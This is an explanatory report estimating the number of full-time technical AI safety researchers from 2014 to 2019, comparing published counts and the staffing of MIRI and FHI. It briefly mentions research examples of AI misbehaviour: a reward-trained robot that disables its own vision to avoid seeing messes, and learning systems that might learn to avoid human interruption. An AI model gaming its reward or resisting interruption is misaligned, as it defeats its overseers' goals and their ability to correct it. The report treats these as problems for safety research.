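# How many people worked full-time on technical AI safety, 2014 to 2019

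## Who counts as a full-time technical AI safety researcher

Technical AI safety research is work in mathematics, computer science or machine learning that aims to make advanced AI systems safe and is done with the risk of a catastrophe in mind. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve through data or trial and error instead of following hand-written rules.) In 2014 the field hardly existed as a profession. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) found that almost all AI safety work that year took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which together spent $1.75 million. By the end of 2019 several dozen people did technical AI safety work at companies, universities and non-profits. Nobody kept an official register, and published figures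 for a single year differ several-fold, partly because information is missing and in good part because of disagreement, often unstated, about whom to count.

### The work itself

Two papers from 2016 show how widely technical AI safety research varied. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a long mathematical paper from MIRI, is about uncertainty over mathematical facts. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly give a one in ten chance that it is a 7. But this violates the laws of probability, which require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) if A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1+1=2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

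Garrabrant and colleagues used a market to model how a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. Each sentence becomes a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability on that day, so 50 cents means 50%. The reasoner passes their test if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently, with a limit on the losses it risks, can make unlimited profits from those prices. They found an algorithm that passes, and proved that any reasoner that passes will settle on about 10% for "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" when *n* is large, provided the digits are hard to predict. The result bears on safety indirectly. A program's output is also a mathematical fact, so a machine that has to predict another program, or itself, faces the same kind of uncertainty as someone guessing the digit. They described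 the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm wastes computing power and its good properties only emerge in the long run.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) worked much closer to existing systems. Its running example is an office cleaning robot that learns from rewards. If the designer rewards it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. If the designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. A penalty for broken vases fixes that one case, but an office holds more breakable things than anyone can list. The paper therefore considers penalizing change in general, measured as the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room and its initial state. But this would make the robot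 resist every change, including those that other people make. It is better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself be harmful when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers can turn this kind of problem into an experiment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one from AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of simulated environments, in which a program has to get from one place to another without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state.

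A logician could have contributed to *Logical Induction* without training a neural network. Both papers still count as technical here because they are about how to build AI systems, whereas strategy research is about what people and governments do with them. Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile of the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours gave examples of strategy questions: how to avoid an arms race between countries, when to expect AI to reach human level, and how governments should respond if machines displace workers. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on the Open Philanthropy Project's grants, Dewey (2017) made the same distinction by source of risk: misalignment risks concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks concern how influential actors will react to such systems.

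### The employers

The main employers were two institutes, three industry labs and a university centre. MIRI, a non-profit and one of the first groups to take the risks seriously, did mathematical research such as *Logical Induction*. FHI, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and closed in 2024, housed both technical and strategy researchers. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, was by Wiblin's account probably the largest group trying to develop general machine intelligence, and had some staff working on safety. Google Brain, another Google AI research group, employed three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI started in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and the stated goal of making AI safe and sharing its research freely. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to do mainly technical work.

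Besides these six, there were scattered academics with grants, who are the hardest group to count. Most of the grants came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that made its first awards in 2015.

### Why anyone counted

Much of the counting came from people who wanted to recruit. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by their size, by how solvable they are and by how neglected they are, and Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, gives the reason: an extra person achieves most on a problem that scores well on all three. A small headcount is about the plainest evidence of neglect there is. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) still made the case with money, and called the work "mostly neglected" on the ground that funding was well under $10 million a year. Wiblin's profile a year later added people, fewer than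 100 worldwide, and gave the problem 8 points out of 12 for neglectedness. Such figures worked. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, quotes several of them and says that they helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. (He had come to think they were too low.)

Recruiters need only the right order of magnitude, so their estimates can't be relied on to distinguish a field of 30 people from one of 60. "Fewer than 100", for example, is a ceiling that fits 30 people as well as 90. Hilton (2023) spent about two days on the figure in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. It was a third higher than an earlier version, but he remarked that the change made no real difference because the field was tiny either way.

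A recruiter may also have little reason to look for people who would make the field seem crowded. This calls for caution, but it doesn't prove that anyone skewed a figure. The recruiters did talk to researchers, and Wiblin's list of interviewees includes people at DeepMind, FHI and MIRI. Farquhar, by contrast, wanted to show people in the field how its effort was spread across approaches and where it might have blind spots. He measured that effort in money, with a few staff numbers.

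### Four choices

Some counts cover only technical work, while others cover all work on AI risk. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives a separate total for governance, policy and what he calls meta-level work, such as his own post. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates about 600 technical workers and 500 others, so quoting the sum nearly doubles the size of the technical field. Including support staff can inflate the count further. Wiblin estimated that around half the staff of a research organisation do other jobs, such as accounting, events and personnel, so counting everyone on a team page can give twice the number of researchers.

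Researchers can be counted by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTE). A headcount includes each person once, whatever share of their time they spend on the work. An FTE is a unit of working time, so two people working half-time make one. Official statistics keep the two separate. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, defines each separately, and *Personell (R&D)*, from the Basque statistics office Eustat, defines "full-time" as spending at least 90% of the working day on research. Writers on AI safety were less strict. McAleese says that he counts only full-time researchers, then says in the next sentence that he is counting FTE. Ten people who each spend one day a week on safety add two to an FTE total but nothing to a count of full-time researchers. The difference matters most at companies, where a researcher might split the week between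 safety and ordinary machine learning, and where Farquhar had to estimate the shares from conversations.

**Motive.** Engineers have always wanted systems that withstand noisy inputs (robustness), that provably meet a specification (verification) or whose workings a person can inspect (interpretability, or transparency). Most of them had no thought of catastrophe. Farquhar left out anyone working on such things "for other reasons", and relied on projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field had pointed out to him. Leech thought this hid a great deal. He started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and proposed a filter for the share of their work that bears on long-term safety:

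SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work that goes into making systems more capable, S the share that goes into short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. Nobody knows these values, and Leech warned against trusting the averages his model produced. But the starting number is so large that an SR of just one in a thousand would add the equivalent of 84 to 103 people, as many as the recruiters' upper bound for the whole world. Leech's discount, which treats adjacent work as 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem, would reduce that to 17 to 21.

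Replies to Leech's post were sceptical. One reader argued that the core problems probably need focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve them by accident. Another said it would be odd to deny that animal welfare is neglected because universities employ many people who study animals. For a headcount, these objections seem right. Leech was estimating useful output, and a hundred thousand academics who each contribute a fraction of a useful result are not full-time safety researchers. But a commenter on Hilton's estimate complained that it left out researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work it counted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an example. It says that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively, yet *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, which defines the field by the long-term risks of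 human-level AI, calls it a landmark of that field. The text alone could not have settled whether its six authors belong in the count.

McAleese uses "researcher" for scientists, engineers and analysts, and his total includes some master's and doctoral students. Hilton left out people who were still building skills for the work, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but weren't designed for it. Doctoral students are hard to classify in research statistics generally. The OECD manual discusses them separately, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office counts them as research staff in its *Headcount of All Research Personnel by sector of performance and year*. Grant lists are also hard to use for counting, because they show the professor who holds a safety grant, who may spend one afternoon a week on it while a student does the rest.

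### Ten people, several totals

A hypothetical group illustrates the effect. It has four full-time technical researchers, two half-time technical researchers, two doctoral students working on technical safety, one strategist and one manager. The students are counted as full-time if they are included.

| Rule | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group, people | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 10 |
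| All research on AI risk, people | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 9 |
| Technical research, people | 4 + 2 + 2 | 8 |
| Technical research, FTE | 4 + 2 + (2 × 0.5) | 7 |
| Technical research without students, people | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Technical research without students, FTE | 4 + (2 × 0.5) | 5 |
| Full-time technical employees only | 4 | 4 |

If one of the four full-timers studies robustness because customers want reliable products, a strict rule on motive would exclude that person and lower the last figure to 3. Two people could therefore count the same group of ten honestly and report totals that differ by more than a factor of three.

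### The rule from here on

From here on, the count covers people whose main paid work or doctoral research was technical AI safety on 31 December of each year, or FTE where a source gives only that. It includes doctoral students whose thesis is on the subject and engineers whose main job is safety research. It excludes strategists, managers, support staff, and grant holders whose main work is something else. Motive is judged by how people or their teams described their own work, as in Farquhar, for lack of anything better. Under these rules, the invented group has eight people, or seven FTE, if the two half-timers have no bigger job elsewhere. If they do, the total is six on either measure.

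The rule misses part-time safety work at the companies. Five researchers who each spent 40% of their time on safety together did as much safety work as two full-time researchers, but none of them is included in the count.

A fixed date matters because researchers moved between organizations. Farquhar notes that several key researchers left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, so a tally of everyone who worked at each place during a year would count some of them twice. He also notes that most of DeepMind's 2016 safety hires arrived right at the end of the year, so a count taken that summer would miss them.

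## Published counts for 2016 to 2020

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the article that records DeepMind's late hires, also gives staff figures for three other employers on the same date. Sebastian Farquhar published it in February 2017, when he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. He gave budgets but no staff numbers for 2014 and 2015. For the end of 2016 he covered the technical groups one by one, whereas most later writers gave a single round number for the whole world.

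### Farquhar's figures for the end of 2016

Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI, the largest technical group. DeepMind probably came second, with 3 to 4 full-time equivalents (FTEs). He wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". The total depends on whether he meant 0.5 to 1.5 at each company, 0.5 to 1.5 across both, or 0.5 at one and 1.5 at the other.

| Reading of "0.5-1.5" | Lowest | Highest |
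|---|---|---|
| Each company | 7 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11 | 7 + 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 14 |
| Both companies together | 7 + 3 + 0.5 = 10.5 | 7 + 4 + 1.5 = 12.5 |
| 0.5 at one, 1.5 at the other | 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 |

The last reading is probably right. Farquhar assumed that a company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He put 2016 safety spending at $450,000 for OpenAI, enough to pay for 1.5 researchers, and $150,000 for Google Brain, enough for 0.5. He based the OpenAI figure on a guess that one person worked on safety full-time and another half-time. For DeepMind he counted one existing researcher and three new hires.

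These totals combine a count of people at MIRI, where seven had a particular job title, with amounts of working time at the companies. At Google Brain, for example, three people had helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year, but Farquhar put the whole group's safety work at about half of one person's time. A count of people whose main job was technical safety would come to 12 to 14: seven at MIRI, four at DeepMind, one or two at OpenAI, and at most one at Google Brain.

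Farquhar said in a footnote that he was relying on "anecdotal hiring information" and that DeepMind had not confirmed its number. An error of one person at DeepMind would change the total by less than a tenth, but the groups he left out affect it far more. He wrote that more than 50 organisations had programmes related to AI safety in 2016, and that they spent about $6.6 million between them. MIRI and the three companies account for roughly half of that. Some of the other half went to strategy, ethics and outreach, which don't belong in a technical count, but some paid for technical work at universities. He gave no staff numbers for those university projects or for FHI's technical researchers, so 12 to 14 is a fairly low floor for the field at the end of 2016.

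Before DeepMind's three new hires arrived, the same four employers had about ten researchers, if the other groups' numbers held steady through the autumn.

### "Fewer than 100" in 2017

Near the top of the 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. In the summary, he gave the same upper limit for people "directly working on the problem".

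The second wording is broader, because the problem as Wiblin described it had a strategic side as well as a technical one. A strategist at FHI would therefore be among the 100. Wiblin also recommended advocacy as a way to help, but his summary listed publicising the cause as an indirect contribution, so whether advocates count depends on how strictly one reads "directly". He put accountants and event managers under "complementary roles", and it isn't clear whether he counted them either.

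Wiblin gave no lower bound, but the spending figures in the same profile give a rough idea of how far below 100 the true number was. He expected the world to spend $9 million on the problem in 2017. MIRI's 2016 budget was $1.75 million for seven research fellows, or $250,000 each, including rent and support staff. At that cost, $9 million would pay for 36 researchers. University researchers cost less, especially doctoral students, and at half the cost the same money would pay for 72. To pay for 100, the average cost would have to fall to $90,000 per person, with nothing spent on conferences or outreach.

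This rough calculation leaves out anyone paid from an ordinary university budget. Still, a total between 36 and 72 for technical and strategy researchers together looks much more likely than 99.

### Todd's 30

In a 2022 Twitter thread, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a much lower figure for 2017 of about 30 researchers. He estimated that the number had since grown to 100, in about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, and compared this with more than 100,000 researchers working on making AI more capable. He was arguing against the idea that AI safety had become saturated with people. McAleese reports the 2017 figure in his 2022 collection of earlier estimates.

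All of these figures are round numbers, and each came from someone whose argument was stronger if the number was small. Readers can see how Todd reached his total for 2022, but he apparently gave the 2017 figure from memory, and McAleese's summary doesn't list the groups behind the figure of 30.

Todd's figure of 30 fits under Wiblin's ceiling of 100, but read separately, the two figures suggest fields of very different sizes. Different scope explains part of the gap. About three quarters of the people in both McAleese's estimate for 2022 and Hilton's for 2023 did technical work. In 2014, by Farquhar's account, the field was divided about evenly between FHI's mostly strategic work and MIRI's technical work. If Wiblin's true total was 100, those shares would imply 50 to 75 technical researchers, still about twice Todd's figure.

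Wiblin's categories make it unlikely that his 100 people "directly working on the problem" included support staff. If it did, that could explain the rest of the gap. He estimates that support staff make up around half of a research organisation, so excluding them would reduce the 50 to 75 to between 25 and 38, a range that includes Todd's 30.

A simpler explanation is that the true total was well below the ceiling. If 30 technical researchers made up between half and three quarters of the field, then 40 to 60 people did technical or strategy research in 2017, which is within the range that $9 million would have paid for. Todd's 30 is also compatible with Farquhar's 12 to 14 at four employers at the end of 2016, if about 16 more people were either hired during 2017 or left out of Farquhar's count. Although Todd gave less evidence for his recollection, it is a better guide to the size of the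 technical field in 2017 than the figure 80,000 Hours published at the time.

### Mindermann's list of September 2018

Sören Mindermann, a machine learning researcher, counted individual people and described the result in *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. The user who started the thread wanted to compare the effort that went into making AI more capable with the effort that went into making it safe. The user would have preferred to compare progress, measured in important ideas, but thought that nearly impossible and settled for money and people, with research hours as the preferred unit.

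For capabilities, another user suggested 10,000 researchers and would not have been surprised if that was wrong by up to a factor of ten. Todd's later figure of over 100,000 is at the edge of that range. The safety field was small enough for an actual count. In September 2018, Mindermann had counted 37 researchers with a safety focus, plus those at MIRI, for whom he gave no number. He also counted 38 people who did safety work "at various levels of part-time". He offered to email people the spreadsheet of names.

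The total depends on how many researchers MIRI had and how much time the 38 part-timers spent on safety. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and McAleese's upper bound for its technical researchers in 2022 was 20, so 7 to 20 is a wide but reasonable range for 2018. The part-timers might have spent anywhere from an afternoon a week to most of their time on safety. The table gives the total with each part-timer counted as zero, a quarter, half, or one full-time researcher.

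| Value of each part-timer | Without MIRI | With 7 at MIRI | With 20 at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 44 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 66.5 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 63 | 76 |
| 1 | 75 | 82 | 95 |

A writer could therefore have reported a field of 44 people or 95 from the same careful list. The top row, at 44 to 57, is the closest to a count of people who worked mainly on technical safety. A few of the part-timers may also belong there, if they spent more time on safety than on anything else.

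Mindermann described the people on his list as mostly aiming at AGI and "at least PhD level". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most mental tasks, so aiming at it is a fair sign that someone had the long-term risks in mind. "Mostly" means that some did not aim at it, and a strict rule on motive would remove them. On the other hand, the list may leave out engineers without a doctorate who spent all their time on safety experiments, whether "PhD level" includes doctoral students or only people who had finished. As a 2018 figure, the count is also slightly incomplete because it misses anyone hired between October and December.

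The user who asked the question remarked that one could probably count safety researchers by hand. Someone from CHAI, who put the centre's Berkeley branch at the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers, thought only people with inside knowledge could do this. Many organisations were opaque about how many people worked there and on which team. Outsiders wouldn't know how many interns or new doctoral students CHAI had, and the CHAI member wasn't sure they could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without help. A list made by one person was therefore probably a few names short.

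Even so, this is the best of the published counts, because Mindermann said what he had counted, separated full-time from part-time work and offered the names to anyone who wanted to check them. If Todd was right about 2017, Mindermann's figures suggest that the technical field grew by 50% to 90% in about a year. That is fast, but Farquhar had forecast that spending would rise by 60% in 2017 alone, from $6.56 million to $10.5 million. Todd's count of 30 may also have been a little low.

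### Fifty in 2020 and "fewer than 100" again

McAleese's collection includes two later figures. The first, from an article on the news site Vox, is about 50 people worldwide working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. The second, from a presentation, is fewer than 100 people working full-time on technical AI alignment in 2021. (He uses "alignment" as another word for AI safety.) Both are narrower than Wiblin's figure because they count only people doing technical work full-time. He doesn't explain how either number was reached.

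Fifty for 2020 is hard to square with the 2018 list. It falls in the middle of the 44 to 57 that Mindermann's full-timers and MIRI would have made two years before, which would mean that the field had stood still. Todd's two figures, 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022, imply growth of about 27% a year:

(100 / 30)^(1/5) ≈ 1.27

At that rate, the field would have had 38 people in 2018, 49 in 2019, 62 in 2020 and 79 in 2021. Vox's figure of 50 is about a fifth below the 2020 value, which is a small difference between two approximate numbers. But if the field had 44 to 57 people in September 2018 and grew at the same 27% a year, it would have had 71 to 92 two years later, and Vox's figure would be much too low.

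Whoever supplied Vox's figure may have had a stricter definition of who counted, or the number may already have been old when the article appeared. A journalist who takes a headcount from an interview or an earlier text can easily attach the article's year to it. Something similar may have happened to another figure. In March 2024, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what had become of a figure "dated from 2020" of only 400 people working on AI safety and governance. The obvious matches are later, since McAleese's total of about 400 was for 2022 and Hilton's was for 2023.

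The figure from the 2021 presentation is easier to accept but less informative, because 79 and nearly every other estimate one might calculate from these sources are below 100. Wiblin used the same words in 2017 for a broader group of people, and both statements would still be true if the technical field had more than doubled in between.

None of these figures is for 2019. The 49 is only an interpolation between two of Todd's round numbers, and it depends on his memory of 2017.

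### Which counts were independent

Farquhar worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which 80,000 Hours, Wiblin's employer, was part of. Farquhar thanked Daniel Dewey for comments or help with the data, and Wiblin interviewed Dewey for his profile. Their spending figures are close and may well come from the same work. Wiblin gives $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017, while Farquhar gives $3.28 million for 2015 and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Farquhar never published a worldwide headcount, so Wiblin could not have copied one from his article, but they probably heard about the size of the field from some of the same people.

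Other sites reprinted or discussed both texts, so a reader may find these figures in four or five places, though they come from only two pieces of work. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, reposted *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* on 20 February 2017 with the same staff figures. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* discussed Farquhar's spending analysis alongside his colleague Max Dalton's mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress. The security trade site American Security Today reprinted Wiblin's profile, including the figure of "fewer than 100".

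Mindermann's list appears to be independent of earlier counts, because he counted individuals and got a number that nobody had published before, but Todd's and Vox's figures may draw on it. Mindermann said that the spreadsheet was in 80,000 Hours' Google group on AI safety, so Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, could easily have seen it before he wrote his 2022 thread. His figure of 30 for 2017 may therefore be partly based on the list, which was made a year later. Vox's figure of 50 may also come from the list, since 37 people plus 13 at MIRI, a plausible number, makes exactly 50. Many other sums make 50, so this doesn't prove a connection, but it is a reason not to treat the Vox figure as confirmation of the list.

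By 2022, 100 had become the conventional round figure. McAleese opened his post by calling it the "generally accepted order-of-magnitude estimate". He then counted 277 technical researchers, organisation by organisation, but his conclusion still gave about 100 as the conservative order of magnitude. Since he kept the round figure despite his own count, a speaker in 2021 who needed a number for a slide may well have used it too.

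That leaves Farquhar's staff figures and Mindermann's list as the only two counts with a published breakdown. They were made nearly two years apart and appear to be independent of each other. Farquhar used budgets and conversations about each employer, while Mindermann counted individual people. But both had ties to the field. Farquhar found his projects through people already working in it, and Mindermann shared his list with a group for people interested in AI safety careers. Every count could therefore have missed a doctoral student who spent all of 2018 on the subject at a university with no ties to either circle.

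## Research staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

Mindermann gave no number for MIRI in 2018, and Farquhar gave none for FHI's technical researchers in 2016. The two institutes' accounts of themselves fill the first gap fairly well and the second for that one year. MIRI published annual reviews, fundraising appeals and hiring announcements, and until 2016 it named nearly every researcher who joined. FHI published less about its staff, most of whom worked on other subjects.

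### From one researcher to seven

MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2014) announced "four new researchers, including two new Friendly AI researchers". Those two, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, worked on "Friendly AI theory", MIRI's term at the time for the mathematics of safe AI. Of the other two, Robby Bensinger spent part of his time describing open problems, and Katja Grace worked part-time on forecasting. Fallenstein and Soares brought the number of technical researchers to three, though counting all four new researchers would give five.

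MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives a higher figure of four full-time technical researchers, but it describes the team in March 2015. The fourth, Patrick LaVictoire, joined that month, so three is right for 31 December 2014. MIRI counted Yudkowsky as full-time even though he was also writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that MIRI valued as outreach, so a full-time-equivalent figure would be somewhat below three.

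MIRI's research team doubled from three to six in 2015. Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) dates the arrival of LaVictoire to March, Jessica Taylor to August, Andrew Critch to September and Scott Garrabrant to December. Soares left research at the start of June to become executive director. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) introduces Critch as the fifth research fellow, which matches this count if Soares was no longer included and Garrabrant had not yet arrived.

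Hiring announcements are less reliable than reviews. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), published on 31 August, lists Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, as a new recruit due to start that autumn. In December MIRI added a note that he had deferred until 2016. The following August, MIRI (2016) still expected him "at a future date", and he isn't among the hires it later named for 2017. A count based on announcements would have included him for two years without evidence that he ever started.

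Growth slowed in 2016. Ryan Carey joined in September as an assistant research fellow, bringing the total to seven. This was a junior post with a fixed term of one or two years, which MIRI compared to a postdoctoral position. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) also reports "seven research fellows and assistant fellows" in March 2017. These are presumably the seven "research fellows" in Farquhar's count, which would make one of his seven an assistant. Carey still counts under the rule used here because his main job was technical safety research.

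### Associates, interns and visitors

A larger group of people outside this core did some research for MIRI. Before 2015 its research associates were mostly unpaid collaborators, some much more involved than others. After a successful fundraiser in the summer of 2015, MIRI began to pay associates, whom it described as researchers at other institutions who spent "significant amounts of time" on its projects. Bourgon names seven for 2015: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Kaj Sotala and Garrabrant, until he joined full-time.

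Adding the other six would raise MIRI's total for 2015 from six to 12, and adding the year's three interns would raise it to 15. Armstrong was also a research fellow at FHI, so a count that included MIRI's associates and FHI's fellows would contain him twice. Demski was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California. MIRI described the associates as being at other institutions, so their main jobs were probably elsewhere, and the count here leaves them out. This may be unfair to Kosoy, whose hours MIRI did not report but who produced what Bourgon called "a large separate corpus of work" on reasoning under mathematical uncertainty.

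Two interns, Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman, spent their time at MIRI in 2015 tidying up older results for publication. A third, Jack Gallagher, arrived that August to turn some of MIRI's tools into code and was still contributing in March 2017. If he worked full-time throughout, he would count under the rule, and the totals would be seven for 2015 and eight for 2016.

MIRI also hosted eight visiting researchers in 2014, including Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, but each came for only a few days or weeks. These three later joined the staff, so a cumulative list of everyone who had worked with MIRI would include them years before MIRI employed them.

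FHI recorded that "ten members of MIRI" flew to Oxford for a workshop in May 2016, but MIRI's core research team had six people at the time. Even an outside observer's count could therefore be a misleading measure of MIRI's research staff.

### Engineers and departures in 2017

2017 is the first year for which the total is unclear. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) names five new research staff: Sam Eisenstat, Demski, Benson-Tilsen and two engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) presented the engineers as the first hires for a new kind of post. Liptrap had spent four years at Google working on the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts, and Tarleton had been lead architect at a search start-up.

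MIRI wanted engineers because it had begun research that depended on writing code and running experiments. Its older mathematical programme had needed people who could work with little guidance, and they were hard to find. Engineers could help carry out experiments that others had thought of. This report counts them because safety research was their main job, but a count of only research fellows would exclude them.

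Several people also left. MIRI wrote that the researchers on its machine learning programme had moved on to other projects on good terms, but it did not name them or say how many there were. Its review of 2016 links three people to that programme: Taylor, who led it; Carey, who supported her; and LaVictoire, for whose project Carey had set up software. If all three left and everyone else stayed, MIRI ended the year with 7 + 5 − 3 = 9 research staff.

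In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight research staff since the end of 2017 and that a ninth, due in February, would bring the team to 20. Subtracting all nine gives a larger number for the end of 2017, 11. The difference may be because MIRI hired two people it didn't name (it wrote that its hires "included" the five), because fewer than three people left, or because it began to count someone like Soares, whom Bourgon had moved out of the research total in 2015. MIRI also wrote in the same appeal that it had doubled the team in two years, which would put the starting point nearer ten. A range of 9 to 11 covers all these estimates.

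MIRI had seven fellows and two engineers at the lower figure. Three of the fellows were new, but the number of fellows was the same as a year earlier.

### Less to go on after 2018

By late November 2018, MIRI was "up two research staff" on the previous December, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI 2018). MIRI updated the appeal on 28 November to announce that it had hired the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, and it's unclear whether the two already included him. Adding two to the 9 to 11 research staff at the end of 2017 gives 11 to 13 at the end of 2018, or up to 14 if Kmett was not one of the two.

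Kmett is also a borderline case for the definition of technical safety work. He was trying to make programming languages that are fast and also allow strong mathematical guarantees, a goal many software engineers share for reasons unrelated to AI safety. But MIRI hired him as part of its effort and used his help on its engineering projects, so the count includes him.

Adding the reported gain of eight gives MIRI 17 to 19 research staff at the end of 2019. The same appeal could be read as giving 20, but that includes Seraphina Nix, who didn't start until February 2020, and someone on a six-month trial, who belongs in the count only if the trial was their main job. MIRI also named three other recent arrivals, Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter and Rafe Kennedy, who account for only part of the gain.

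The record of MIRI's staff from 2017 on is much less complete than the one for 2015, which gives the month of every arrival. From early 2017 MIRI increasingly kept its results private, and its review of that year didn't appear until November 2018. After that, the main evidence is the net change in staff reported in each fundraising appeal. A net increase of eight could mean eight arrivals and no departures, or 12 arrivals and four departures. Some names appear only in passing. For example, MIRI (2018) mentioned in a footnote to its summer update that a workshop participant called Ben had joined. Bylines on MIRI's papers can't supply the missing information either, because by 2019 most of its work wasn't public.

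Spending is a poor substitute for a headcount. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, about $3.5 million in 2018 and around $6 million in 2019. At its 2016 cost of $250,000 per researcher, $6 million would pay for 24 researchers, but MIRI had at most 19. Its spending per researcher had risen above $300,000, so an estimate based on the 2016 figure would have been at least a quarter too high.

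These figures are limited, but they narrow the range for Mindermann's list. MIRI probably had between 9 and 13 research staff in September 2018, depending on when that year's two arrivals joined. Adding the 37 full-time researchers he listed outside MIRI gives a total of 46 to 50, compared with 44 to 57 using the wider guess for MIRI.

### FHI, where most of the staff did something else

FHI's budget is a poor guide to the size of its technical staff. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of FHI and MIRI at about $1 million each, but FHI's work in 2014 was mostly strategic, with what *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* calls "limited technical work". Armstrong did some of that technical work, including a 2014 report with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct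 it or switch it off. He also wrote about AI arms races, which is strategy. Without a staff list, it isn't possible to say how many people at FHI worked mainly on technical safety in 2014 or 2015.

FHI's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by a third, to "around 24 in total including research staff, research associates, and support staff". That implies about 18 people a year earlier. The review's section on technical AI safety concerns only a few of the 2016 group.

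Armstrong and Owain Evans are the clearest cases. Armstrong worked with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on learning systems that people can interrupt repeatedly without the systems learning from the interruptions, since they might otherwise learn to avoid them. Evans led work on programs that learn with a human overseer and ran an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning. FHI also hired Jan Leike as its machine learning research fellow in 2016, but he moved to DeepMind and stayed on only as an associate, so lists of people at FHI and DeepMind at the end of the year would both include him.

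Eric Drexler may be a third. He was studying how AI could automate research and development while remaining safe, but he also attended a workshop on biological engineering and helped to organise one on building materials atom by atom, so AI safety may not have been his main job. FHI therefore had two or three technical safety researchers at the end of 2016. The count might be higher if any of that year's research interns, Daniel Filan, David Abel and Fiona Furnari, were still there in December, but FHI did not give the dates of their internships.

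The other 21 or 22 people did a wide range of work. Nick Bostrom and Miles Brundage studied AI strategy and policy. Piers Millett came from a United Nations unit to work on biological weapons and biotechnology. Toby Ord was preparing a book on existential risk. FHI had recruited the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up a separate institute for effective altruism, the study of how to do the most good. Kathryn Mecrow was the administrative officer, and Katja Grace and Allan Dafoe were associates who worked on surveys and politics.

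Counting all 24 as AI safety researchers would therefore overstate FHI's technical safety staff by a factor of 8 to 12. Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI, had also started a research group on the global politics of AI with 11 members and more than 30 volunteers. Adding that group to the institute's staff would give a total of more than 60 people, of whom only two or three were technical safety researchers.

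FHI planned to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus" in 2017 and was looking for a specialist in international relations. In mid-2017, FHI (2017) described its researchers' work by subject, with Bostrom and Brundage under strategy, but this is not a headcount. Growth in the whole institute after 2016 can't be used to measure growth in its technical staff, because the planned hiring was in strategy.

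### The year-by-year figures

The figures below are for 31 December or the nearest date on which either institute described its staff.

| Institute and year | Low | High | Source and sum |
|---|---|---|---|
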